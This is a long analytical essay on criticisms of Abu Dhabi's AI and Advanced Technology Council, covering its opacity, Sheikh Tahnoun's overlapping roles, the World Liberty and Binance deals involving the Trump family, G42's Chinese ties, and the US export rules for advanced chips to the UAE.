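# Criticisms of Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council

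## What the council is and what it makes public

The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC) sets policy on artificial intelligence for Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates that form the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's president, issued the law establishing it on 22 January 2024 in his role as ruler of Abu Dhabi, and the council is a body of the emirate. According to Gulf Today's *UAE President establishes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2024), he made Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan (also spelled Tahnoon) chairman and the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, vice chairman. Tahnoun is the ruler's brother and one of his deputies. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company.

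Critics say that the council is opaque, that Tahnoun's roles conflict, that the companies around him could pass American technology to China, and that the state could misuse large AI data centres or fail to secure them. The first complaint bears most directly on the council itself.

The Abu Dhabi Media Office said in 2024 that the council's job is to develop and implement policies and strategies on research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists more functions, which go well beyond advising. According to the entry, the council draws up financing plans, picks investment priorities, starts its own investment and research initiatives and develops digital infrastructure. The database mistakenly files the law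 as a national measure of the central government, which is understandable given who signed it. The council is also easy to confuse with a separate ministerial council for AI and development, apparently a federal one, which is chaired by another of the ruler's brothers, Sheikh Mansour, and appears in Al-Ittihad's *برئاسة منصور بن زايد.. «الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية» يستعرض مستجدات المنظومة التقنية* (2026).

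### The companies and the members

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has sat on the council from the start. Core42, G42's cloud and computing subsidiary, is connected to the council through G42. Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund that invests the emirate's money, and its chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is now the council's secretary general.

MGX, a technology investment company, has a closer tie to the council. The council announced MGX's creation on 11 March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The announcement does not establish whether the council owns MGX, supervises it or has any other formal power over it. Al Mubarak is vice chair of MGX, and another council member, Jassem Al Zaabi, sits on its board.

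The ruler has set the council's membership three times. The law firm Akin, in *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025), dates the second resolution to 12 February 2025. The third names Al Mubarak as secretary general. Two Indian newspapers, Lokmat Times and The Tribune, carried the Emirati state news agency's story about it on 23 October 2025, both under the headline *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence & Advanced Technology Council* (2025).

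In the table, an asterisk marks a member known to chair, run or sit on the board of a company or fund that the council's policy affects. Members without an asterisk may also hold such posts.

| Resolution | Total members | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 6 | Tahnoun* (chairman), Khaled bin Mohamed (vice chairman), Khaldoon Al Mubarak*, Jassem Al Zaabi*, Faisal Al Bannai*, Peng Xiao* |
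| February 2025 | 9 | Ahmed Al Mazrouei, Sultan Al Jaber, Mohamed Al Suwaidi |
| October 2025 | 11 | Humaid Abushibs, Ahmed Al Kuttab |

Middle East AI News reports most of the company posts in *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council*, its article on the February 2025 change. Al Zaabi chairs the telecoms group e& and the emirate's Department of Finance. Al Bannai chairs EDGE, a state defence technology group, and is secretary general of a second government body for technology research. The outlet listed these posts again after the October change, in *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council*. Of the six original members, only the crown prince has no asterisk. The council has nearly doubled in size since it began, and all six are still members.

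### What "opaque" means here

Opacity here means that a public body has not published the information outsiders need to judge it, and they cannot get it elsewhere. Secrecy about a single deal and lack of independence are separate complaints. If MGX declined to reveal the price of a stake it had bought, the council could still be open about its own powers and spending. The council's lack of independence is public knowledge, because the government announces that the ruler picks every member, that his brother chairs the meetings, and that the head of Abu Dhabi's biggest AI company helps to set the emirate's AI policy. One can therefore object to this arrangement without calling it hidden.

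Few critics accuse the council by name of opacity. American policymakers, think tanks and rights groups mostly name Tahnoun, G42 or MGX, perhaps because foreign governments deal with companies when chips are sold and investments approved. There is no detailed case against the council to examine, so the complaint has to be judged on the published record.

Arab Lawyers Network's *إحصائية النشاط التشريعي لدولة الإمارات العربية المتحدة خلال العام 2024* (2024), a legal database's list of the year's Emirati legislation, includes the law that created the council as Law No. (3) of 2024. The network compiles the list from official gazettes and government websites, so the government has very likely published the law. The February 2024 edition of the emirate's monthly gazette, Abu Dhabi Government's *الجريدة الرسمية* (2024), contains no laws, though a decision in it cites Law No. (1) of the same year,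 on a heritage authority. The only law in the March edition, Abu Dhabi Government's *الجريدة الرسمية* (2024), is No. (4). No. (3) should therefore be in the January edition, since the ruler issued it that month.

So the text is probably public in Arabic, and the evidence does not support the claim that the council rests on a secret law. The text is harder to find in English. The Abu Dhabi Government's *Policies and Legislations* page offers the gazette in Arabic and English from 2009 onwards, but the newest editions listed there are from 2023.

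Official descriptions of the council have given it a growing role. In January 2024 the Abu Dhabi Media Office described it as developing and implementing policies. In February 2025 the office added that the council had been "regulating" them, and that October it credited the council with spearheading funding, investment and research programmes. In 2026 the state news agency called it the highest authority in Abu Dhabi for AI projects, investments and research, in a story Al Bayan published as *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس* (2026). Maybe only the phrasing has changed, and "regulating" is just a loose translation. But the wording matters because a body that regulates an industry, funds it and gives its executives seats needs stronger safeguards than one that writes strategies. The announcements leave it uncertain which of these the council is, though the law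 should settle it.

The Al Bayan story on the council's meeting of 6 October 2026 is a fair sample of what the public learns about its discussions and decisions. All eleven members attended. They reviewed the UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, research, the recruitment of specialists, support for open-source models, and the government's plan to run entirely on AI by 2027. Tahnoun spoke about directing investment and research towards building a scientific base in the emirate. The story is useful as a record of the agenda and attendance, but it isn't a set of minutes. It reports no decisions or sums of money, and doesn't record who argued for what. The council has, however, made at least one large decision public, the creation of MGX.

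The three membership announcements and the October 2026 story do not mention the council's budget, rules on conflicts of interest, a route of appeal or outside audit. This is weak evidence that the information is unpublished. An appointment notice would not normally include a budget, and some of these details could well be in Law No. (3) or in the Department of Finance's accounts. The omissions show only that the council has not published the information where it publishes its other news.

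The missing conflict rules are probably the most serious of these four gaps. The usual safeguard is recusal, in which a member declares an interest and leaves the room while the others decide. Peng Xiao was at the October meeting, where one of the subjects was the UAE–US campus that his company is building. Without a published rule and minutes, outsiders can't tell whether he stepped out for that item or whether there was anything to decide.

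The obvious body to audit the council is Abu Dhabi's public auditor, the Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority. The government published the law that organises the authority in English in the October edition of *The Official Gazette* (2023). It is unclear whether the authority examines the council, or whether it would publish what it found.

Abu Dhabi's lawmakers write complaint routes into some statutes. Under Law No. (4) of 2024, published in the March gazette, any prisoner may complain to the prison's director, orally or in writing, and ask him to pass the complaint to the public prosecutor. The comparison is loose, because a council that decides where investment goes affects companies more than individuals. Still, a firm that loses out under the council's priorities would want to know whom it can ask to reconsider.

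### Compared with what?

Judging by what it is known to publish, the AIATC discloses far less than US law requires of most outside committees that advise the federal government. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, each of these committees must file a charter that states its duties and estimated yearly cost, announce its meetings in advance, hold them in public unless a legal exemption applies, and keep detailed minutes that people can inspect. The act covers the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress provided for in a 2020 law.

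The comparison may not be the right one, because an American advisory committee only advises. Senior officials in Washington who make decisions, such as the members of the National Security Council, also meet behind closed doors, and the 1972 act exempts committees made up entirely of government employees. The AIATC is harder to place because it has the powers of an inner cabinet but also seats the chief executive of G42. Under the American rules, putting a company executive on an official committee often triggers the duty to be open. It would also be odd to demand less openness from the AIATC because it has more power than an advisory committee.

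Comparing the council with other bodies in the Emirates avoids some of these difficulties. The federal government also created a council in 2024, for education and community development, and anyone can read its founding law in English as UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law No. (42) of 2024* (2024). The Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's main governing body, is a closer comparison, and the AIATC's vice chairman heads it. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting to use agentic* (2026) reported that the Executive Council's September 2026 meeting approved an expansion of the emirate's Liveability Strategy and a nurseries project. The government also prints numbered Executive Council resolutions in the gazette, including several in March 2024 that set the boundaries of investment zones. The gazette includes rules from lesser bodies too, such as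 one in the February edition from the agriculture authority, under which certain farms with poor water must keep at least 100 sheep, or a set number of some other animal, to qualify for a licence.

The best reply to the whole complaint is that a ruler's council is how Abu Dhabi governs, and that it works quickly. Both points have some merit. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) suggested that the new body brought technology policy closer to the ruler and the Executive Council, which is a reasonable aim if technology is to replace oil income. The council also moved faster than a parliamentary committee would have, announcing MGX seven weeks after the ruler issued the law founding the council.

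The reply explains why a few powerful people decide in private, but not why so little is published afterwards. Publishing a resolution a month after the meeting would not have delayed MGX, and the Executive Council, which is just as much a ruler's council, does so. The AIATC's decisions may reach the public under other names, as Executive Council resolutions or departmental orders. The secretary general of the Executive Council attended the October 2026 meeting, which is consistent with this but does not prove it. If so, a public list matching the AIATC's decisions to the resolutions that carry them out would answer much of the complaint and slow the council very little.

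## One official over security, state investment and AI policy

Tahnoun was already among the most powerful men in Abu Dhabi when his brother put him in charge of the council. The table lists his posts relevant to AI.

| Post | Since |
|---|---|
| National security adviser of the UAE | 2016 |
| Chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest state fund | 2023 |
| Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | 2023 |
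| Chairman of the council | January 2024 |
| Chairman of MGX | 2024 |
| Chairman of G42 | by April 2024 |

Abu Dhabi has reorganised its state funds, so older profiles that also list him as chairman of ADQ, a smaller fund, are probably out of date. In a February 2026 letter, House Oversight Democrats (2026) called him chairman of "the Emirates wealth fund", but the Emirates has several, including Mubadala.

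### The argument from his posts

Critics rarely spell the argument out, but it seems to have four premises:

- Tahnoun makes AI policy for Abu Dhabi.
- He chairs companies that gain from that policy.
- He oversees national security.
- No independent body checks him.

If all four are true, he can steer public money and state power towards his own companies, and nobody in Abu Dhabi outside his family can stop him.

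His council, company and national security posts are all public knowledge. It is hard to dispute that the companies gain, since G42 is building the UAE–US campus and the council itself announced MGX. How he uses his security post in dealings with AI companies is not public. A national security adviser can plausibly influence what the state keeps secret and whose technology the security services buy, and either could help G42 against a rival.

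The claim that nobody independent checks Tahnoun is the weakest, because it rests mostly on a lack of public information. Outsiders don't know whether the emirate's public auditor examines the council. The ruler can dismiss Tahnoun, which is a real check but hardly an independent one. The strongest checks are foreign. The US government decides which advanced American chips G42 may buy, and American partners can withdraw. These checks protect American technology, but they don't help an Emirati company that loses a contract to G42.

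A defender could argue that the roles don't conflict if the companies belong to the state, because Abu Dhabi gains when the companies gain, and putting one man over policy and investment keeps the two aligned. I think this is a decent defence of a state fund, but it is much weaker for a company in which the official has a large stake of his own. House Oversight Democrats describe Tahnoun as G42's controlling shareholder.

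### The World Liberty and Binance deals

Donald Trump, his sons and the family of the property developer Steve Witkoff launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024. On 31 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoun's lieutenants had secretly signed a deal to buy 49% of it for $500 million. The price valued the four-month-old company at just over $1 billion.

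*American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, uses press reports to reconstruct the events leading up to the stake purchase. In November 2024 Trump named Witkoff his special envoy to the Middle East. Witkoff went to the UAE for a cryptocurrency conference and met Tahnoun. About a week later, two companies called Aryam Investment 1 were formed, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi. Aryam bought the stake some weeks after that.

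The buyers paid $250 million at first, according to House Oversight Democrats. About $187 million of it went to Trump family entities, including one in which Trump personally owns a 70% stake, and $31 million went to entities tied to Witkoff. The deal also gave two of the five seats on World Liberty's board to G42 executives Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, the company's general counsel. They joined Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser and kept his job at G42.

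Peng Xiao's seat on the council is the closest link between it and this affair. He was helping to set Abu Dhabi's AI policy and directing a company in which the American president's family had a large interest, while G42 was seeking American chips. But neither the staff report nor the Democrats' letters mention the council. Their main targets are Trump and Witkoff, followed by Tahnoun and his companies.

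The Binance deal was larger, though the family received less money from it. In March 2025 Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced a $2 billion investment by MGX. In May World Liberty announced that MGX would pay in USD1, World Liberty's new stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, in this case one dollar. The issuer typically invests the dollars it receives in safe assets such as government debt and keeps the interest. World Liberty therefore got the income on the $2 billion for as long as Binance held the tokens, but could not spend the $2 billion itself.

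That income is still substantial. The staff report quotes a Bloomberg calculation that a 4% return would yield $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family. In her newsletter, Molly White relays a New Yorker estimate that the family would make around $168 million if the money stays in USD1 until Trump's term ends. The New Yorker presumably assumed a higher return or a bigger family share, since $30 million a year would total much less. The deal also made USD1 look like a serious currency, raising its total value from $127 million to over $2.1 billion.

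The staff report says Tahnoun "owned and controlled" MGX. But Senate Banking Democrats (2026), in a letter from the same month, call MGX "state-backed", and House Oversight Democrats say G42 co-owns it. G42 founded MGX with Mubadala, which the state owns. "Controlled" is fair, because Tahnoun chairs both MGX and G42, but "owned" goes too far unless he has an undisclosed stake in MGX.

Critics tend to make two accusations about the $2 billion, but which one applies depends on whose money it was. If it was the state's, a foreign government did business that enriched a sitting president. If it was Tahnoun's own, a public official was using his private fortune to seek favor with the government that licenses his company's chips.

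### The Democrats' ten policy actions

The Democrats were the minority in both houses of Congress when they wrote the staff report and the letters, so they could not compel anyone to testify or hand over records. Almost all of the report's footnotes cite news stories or official announcements. The report and the letters of February, June and August 2026 all cite the same Wall Street Journal article about the 49% stake and do not corroborate its account.

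The staff report also lists ten actions that it says the Trump administration took to the UAE's benefit. The last column below is not part of the Democrats' list.

| Date | Action | Who gained most directly |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | A Treasury-led committee cleared G42's investment in Cerebras, an American chip company | G42 and Cerebras |
| 8 May 2025 | The Treasury announced a fast track for known foreign investors | Foreign investors, including Emirati ones |
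| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department withdrew a rule capping chip exports | Many countries, including the UAE |
| 13 May 2025 | The State Department approved a $1.4 billion arms sale | The UAE's armed forces |
| 14 May 2025 | The two governments announced a preliminary deal on 500,000 advanced chips | The UAE, with a fifth of the chips for G42 |
| 29 May 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped a lawsuit against Binance | Binance |
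| 22 October 2025 | Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | Zhao and Binance |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorised the sale of 35,000 chips to G42 | G42 |
| 22 January 2026 | MGX gained 15% of TikTok's American business | MGX |
| 23 February 2026 | G42 announced its role in a State Department programme to secure AI supply chains | G42 |

Half of the list concerns G42 or MGX directly, but some of the entries are weak. The TikTok stake was a private purchase, though the sale needed the US government's approval, and the last item is a company's press announcement. The withdrawn export rule had set caps for many countries besides the UAE. The report's summary also refers to overturned convictions for UAE-based cryptocurrency companies, but the list contains a dropped lawsuit and the pardon of one man. Binance became headquartered in the UAE only in December 2025,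 after both.

A bigger problem is that the list leaves out any decisions that went against the UAE and doesn't compare it with similar countries. The Commerce Department's November 2025 authorisation, for example, covered a Saudi company as well as G42. Saudi Arabia is an imperfect comparison because it has its own business ties to the Trump family, but a fair test would still compare the UAE's treatment with that of countries that had not invested in World Liberty.

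Democrats in Congress have written letters seeking the evidence that the report lacks. On 11 February 2026, fifteen House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to review the chip approvals. They wanted to know whether Tahnoun's stake had influenced the decision, whether the White House or the department had made it, and whether any officials had objected. On 23 June, five senior Senate Democrats urged the Republican chairmen of their committees to hold hearings at once, so that officials would have to explain under oath what they knew about the payments and when they knew it.

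The August letter is narrower. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a July 2026 rule that gave some Emirati companies access to controlled American technology without export licences (Senate Banking Democrats, 2026). She called the timing alarming but did not mention World Liberty in any of her seven questions. She asked what analysis of the security risks the department had done, whether other departments had raised concerns, and why it had made an exception for the UAE. The narrower focus may have been good tactics, because a department can more easily refuse to discuss the president's motives than explain why it has no risk analysis.

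### Conflict, influence and exchange

IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported on 26 November that the White House and World Liberty deny any conflict of interest. Fortune (2026) printed a similar denial in February and said a G42 spokesperson had not immediately responded. *Democrats prepare Trump financial investigations after $2.2 billion disclosure* (Deese, 2026) reports that Trump has also denied a conflict of interest over his cryptocurrency gains in general.

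People on both sides fail to distinguish between three claims that need different evidence: that a conflict of interest existed, that it influenced decisions, and, most seriously, that Tahnoun and Trump exchanged favours.

An official has a conflict of interest when a private interest could sway how he does his public job, whether or not it does. If the Journal's account is right, Trump had one, because he owned most of an entity that took money from an official whose company needed the Trump administration's permission to buy chips. Even if his sons run the business, he still profits as an owner. Witkoff's position was similar. World Liberty said in May 2025 that he was in the process of fully divesting, though White notes that he still had a financial interest that August. The denials are hard to accept unless the reported facts are wrong or "conflict" means something narrower than usual.

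Tahnoun's conflict is less clear-cut. He reportedly asked American officials for chips after the investment, and G42 stood to receive some of them. But Abu Dhabi wanted those chips too, so his public and private interests aligned. They would diverge over how to share the chips among Emirati companies or, if the money was public, over whether a stake in a new cryptocurrency company was a sensible use of $500 million. Forbes said in a headline, cited in the staff report, that the deal made no financial sense for the Emiratis. It is unclear who in Abu Dhabi approved the deal or whether the council had any part in it.

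The evidence of influence is mostly timing. *Trump's administration keeps rewarding his foreign business partners*, by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), argues that the UAE is part of a wider pattern in which policy decisions have benefited foreign governments and companies linked to Trump's finances. A pattern is better evidence than a single case, but Trump has business partners in many countries and the United States makes decisions that help many countries, so some overlap would occur by chance.

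One rival explanation is that the chips were a reward for the UAE's support of the American war in Iran, as a Wall Street Journal headline described them on 14 July 2026. Warren's letter cites the story in a footnote about the World Liberty investment but does not discuss this explanation. It fits the July 2026 rule well but cannot explain the decisions of 2025, which preceded the war's start in February 2026.

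The wish to draw the UAE away from China better explains the earlier decisions. The staff report itself says G42 had allegedly promised to sell its Chinese holdings in return for American technology. Members of Congress were already worried about Microsoft's partnership with G42 in July 2024, two months before World Liberty existed. So the policy of aligning G42 with the United States began under President Biden, though his officials hesitated over the most advanced chips. A new administration with a more relaxed view of export controls would probably have approved more of them anyway.

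None of this rules out influence. The investment could have enlarged or sped up a deal that was coming anyway, and reports that the White House overruled career staff on the July 2026 rule raise suspicion. Influence of this kind seems quite plausible to me, but the public evidence isn't enough to distinguish it from ordinary foreign policy.

An exchange of favours would require an agreement or understanding that the money was for the decisions. No public document or witness has so far shown one, and the staff report says only that the facts "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The high price of the stake suggests that Tahnoun wanted more than a financial return, but he could have been buying goodwill, which would not require an agreement.

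### The lawsuit and the new Congress

The US Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause covers this situation without requiring proof of a bargain. It bars the president from taking profits, gains or advantages from foreign governments unless Congress consents, as CREW's *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses* explains. CREW sued Trump under the clause in his first term. Two federal appeals courts ruled in its favour, but the Supreme Court dismissed the cases as moot after he left office, without settling the legal questions.

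A shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, has brought a new case. Henderson (2026), in *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*, reported in October that the suit accuses Trump and World Liberty of "corruptly profiting" from the Emirati deals. World Liberty replied that it follows all US laws. The shareholder will probably have to show personal harm from the deals, which is harder for an investor in a competitor than for the competitor itself. Ownership matters here too, because the clause covers payments from "any King, Prince, or foreign State". Mubadala's part in MGX therefore helps the plaintiff. Aryam's money is harder to classify if it came from Tahnoun's private fortune, since "Prince" in the eighteenth century usually meant a reigning ruler.

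Congress may get further than the courts. It is unclear whether the inspector general opened the review that House Democrats wanted, or whether Lutnick answered Warren. But the Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections and will be able to subpoena records and witnesses from January 2027. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) reported that their targets include Trump's cryptocurrency projects and his family's dealings with foreign investors. Robert Garcia, who signed the February letter, is in line to chair the House Oversight Committee. Gioino (2026), in *‘Lawyer up’*, expected World Liberty to be the first family business to face scrutiny. World Liberty is also seeking a national bank charter, which an arm of the Treasury must approve.

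Subpoenas could settle several open questions. World Liberty's records should show who backed Aryam, whether it paid the second $250 million, and what the G42 executives on the board discussed. Commerce Department files could show who asked for the chip approvals and who objected. But Congress has no practical way to make Tahnoun, a foreign security adviser, testify or to obtain the council's papers in Abu Dhabi.

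## Links to China and the risk that American chips are diverted

Members of Congress distrusted G42 because it had worked closely with Chinese firms, long before they learned of Tahnoun's stake in World Liberty Financial. They fear diversion, in which someone passes controlled chips, access to them or related know-how to a party not allowed to have them. They usually name G42 rather than the council. The council is connected to the issue through its members and its reviews of the UAE–US campus, where many of the chips will go.

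### Three kinds of diversion

The simplest form of diversion is to ship the chips onward. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported that the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the most sought-after AI chips, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. The UAE would also suit smugglers, because about 60% of Chinese trade flowing to the Middle East passes through it, according to an Emirati estimate cited by the Washington Institute, an American think tank. The main safeguards are locked sites, checks on where the chips are, and an American export control officer posted to the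 UAE.

A Chinese company could also rent the chips remotely by sending its data to an Emirati data centre, training a model there and downloading the result. Counting the servers would not reveal this, because none would be missing. The safeguard is to check who the customers are and monitor what they run, but a Chinese company could rent through a front company registered elsewhere. The public evidence about the UAE concerns the opportunity to do this and does not identify any customer who has done it.

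Know-how is even harder to guard, because people carry it with them and share it through research. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) published a letter in which its chairman, Michael McCaul, and fellow Republican John Moolenaar warned about such "intangibles" as well as hardware. Companies can screen staff, separate their networks and stop working with Chinese partners, but export licences for chips do little to protect know-how.

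The most serious allegation against G42 is that its technology helped Chinese missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US intelligence believed this. If this is true, the company has already contributed to the kind of harm that export controls are meant to prevent. But outsiders can't examine the intelligence, and the allegation doesn't concern the chips that the US has since approved.

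### G42's Chinese partners

Shortly before G42 was founded in 2018, Peng Xiao concluded a deal between Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and Pegasus, the part of an Emirati security firm that he ran, according to the Washington Institute. During the Covid pandemic G42 worked on virus detection with BGI, a Chinese genetics company, and on vaccine production with Sinopharm, another Chinese company. It joined BGI again in March 2023 for a programme to sequence Emiratis' genomes, although the Pentagon had already blacklisted BGI Genomics as a Chinese military entity. G42's investment arm also owned a stake worth an estimated $100 million in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent.

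None of these ties is diversion in itself. A vaccine partnership does not give China chips, and a minority stake in ByteDance earns dividends but provides no way to send the company technology. American officials worried more about Chinese firms working on the same networks as American ones, where they could spy on the American firms or learn from them.

The pressure on G42 built up over eight months. White House officials reportedly raised concerns with Tahnoun in June 2023, and in November the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Chinese companies. Fortune (2023) reported that Peng Xiao promised in December to phase out Huawei hardware and cited the American lead in AI as one reason to drop his Chinese partners. On 3 January 2024 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42. The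 ruler of Abu Dhabi established the council less than three weeks later. In February G42 announced that its investment arm had sold all its Chinese holdings.

The divestment may have been incomplete. G42's China fund reportedly went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company in Tahnoun's business network, which would take the shares off G42's books but leave them within his reach. This probably matters less for chip security than the removal of Huawei equipment, since managing a fund does not require access to a data centre. It matters more for judging whether Tahnoun has chosen between the United States and China.

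A Wall Street Journal story from July 2026, relayed by The Jerusalem Post, gives the most detailed account of how Washington came to trust G42. The CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess the company's leadership, technology partners and security. Over time, Emirati officials learned through him what they had to change to get American technology. G42 then replaced Chinese equipment and accepted more security requirements, and US intelligence officials grew less suspicious.

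This is decent evidence that the changes were real, because a trained investigator was looking at the company while it made them. It is weaker as an independent assessment, because the investigator was also helping G42 to pass. McCaul and Moolenaar were not persuaded. In a July 2024 letter, they asserted that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade American export controls, but they didn't name the entities or give a source.

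Other Emirati companies have also dealt with Huawei. Etisalat, which is now called e& and chaired by council member Jassem Al Zaabi, hired Huawei to build its 5G towers in 2019. Emirati companies and agencies kept signing deals with Huawei until at least February 2024. Even if G42 cut all its ties to Huawei, that would not end every tie between Huawei and companies run by council members.

### From Microsoft's investment to 35,000 chips

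Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies signed a security agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, that the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes as binding. McCaul and Moolenaar acknowledged that Microsoft would restrict sensitive technology in the deal's first phase. They wanted a formal intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the second phase, in which Microsoft would export such technology to the UAE. It is unclear whether the intelligence agencies wrote that assessment.

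The Trump administration promised far more chips than it then approved. The preliminary plan of May 2025 called for 500,000 chips a year, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute. In October, American companies got permission to bring chips into the UAE but G42 did not, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for G42 on condition that the company met "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

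| Date | Step | Chips for G42 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Preliminary US–UAE plan | Up to 100,000 a year |
| October 2025 | First approvals, for American companies only | None |
| November 2025 | Approval for G42 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, a Blackwell model |
| By May 2026 | First delivery to the UAE | A "first batch" of unstated size |
| July 2026 | New export rule | No numerical limit |

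*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Just Security, 2026) estimates that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the planned five-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.75 million. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of 35,000 chips in a few buildings, but it would be harder to monitor who uses 1.75 million.

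### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of the remaining limits. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moves the UAE out of two country groups subject to restrictions on missile technology and on chemical and biological goods, and into group A:5, which includes close American partners. Countries in that group can normally receive certain military and dual-use goods without a licence for each shipment, under a standing permission called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA).

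However, the UAE did not get the full benefits of group A:5. Only recipients that BIS has approved can use STA, and the rule keeps a special licence requirement for AI chips going to anyone else in the country.

| Recipient | Advanced AI chips | STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
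| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | No automatic approval |
| Other companies in the UAE | Licence needed | No | May ask BIS for approved status |

MGX gets less than the headlines suggested, because BIS's promise to it is one sentence in the explanatory part of the document and does not change the regulations. The government agencies get the most, but the rule does not specify whether they include the bodies of a single emirate. If they do, the council itself could receive AI chips without a licence.

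Some controls still apply to everyone. If an approved buyer is purchasing chips for somebody else, every end user must be on the list too. Approved recipients remain subject to separate restrictions on dangerous uses and forbidden users, and BIS still requires licences for companies with Chinese parents, wherever they are. These controls mostly address shipping chips to the wrong party, and the rule contains no conditions on remote access.

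G42's permission ends on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. By then G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" or apply to keep their approved status. The rule doesn't explain why BIS chose 270 days or define a US company. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes the phrase to mean a company with its headquarters in the United States. This reading is reasonable because the rule describes the eight American companies as "U.S.-headquartered", but Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42.

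G42 seems to be preparing for the stricter reading. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 said it does not comment on confidential discussions. Selling a majority stake should also end Tahnoun's control of G42 and weaken the complaint about his conflicting roles, whereas moving its headquarters could leave him in control.

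### The argument over the rule

*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Warren attacked the rule on the day BIS announced it and called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify. In a letter to Lutnick on 19 August, House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks objected that his department had upgraded the UAE without evidence that the country had fully cut off cooperation with China on AI (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Their most useful question was what the UAE had changed to persuade the department that the risk of diversion was gone.

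The letter overstates how badly Washington treated the UAE before. It describes the UAE's old country groups as subject to American arms embargoes, yet the State Department had approved an arms sale to the country in May 2025. The letter's questions about process are stronger. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked whether the State, Energy and Defense departments had agreed to the change. Under the rule, the commerce secretary decides on new approved recipients within 30 days and has to consult only the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, not the Pentagon, even though many of the goods are military.

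The most specific argument comes from the Carnegie scholars, who point out that the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres were conditions of the export licences, so they lapsed when G42 stopped needing licences. They also argue that the United States gave up control over compute and got no new security commitments in return. BIS expects the rule to spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, each of which would have been a chance to impose conditions, and to save $950 in paperwork.

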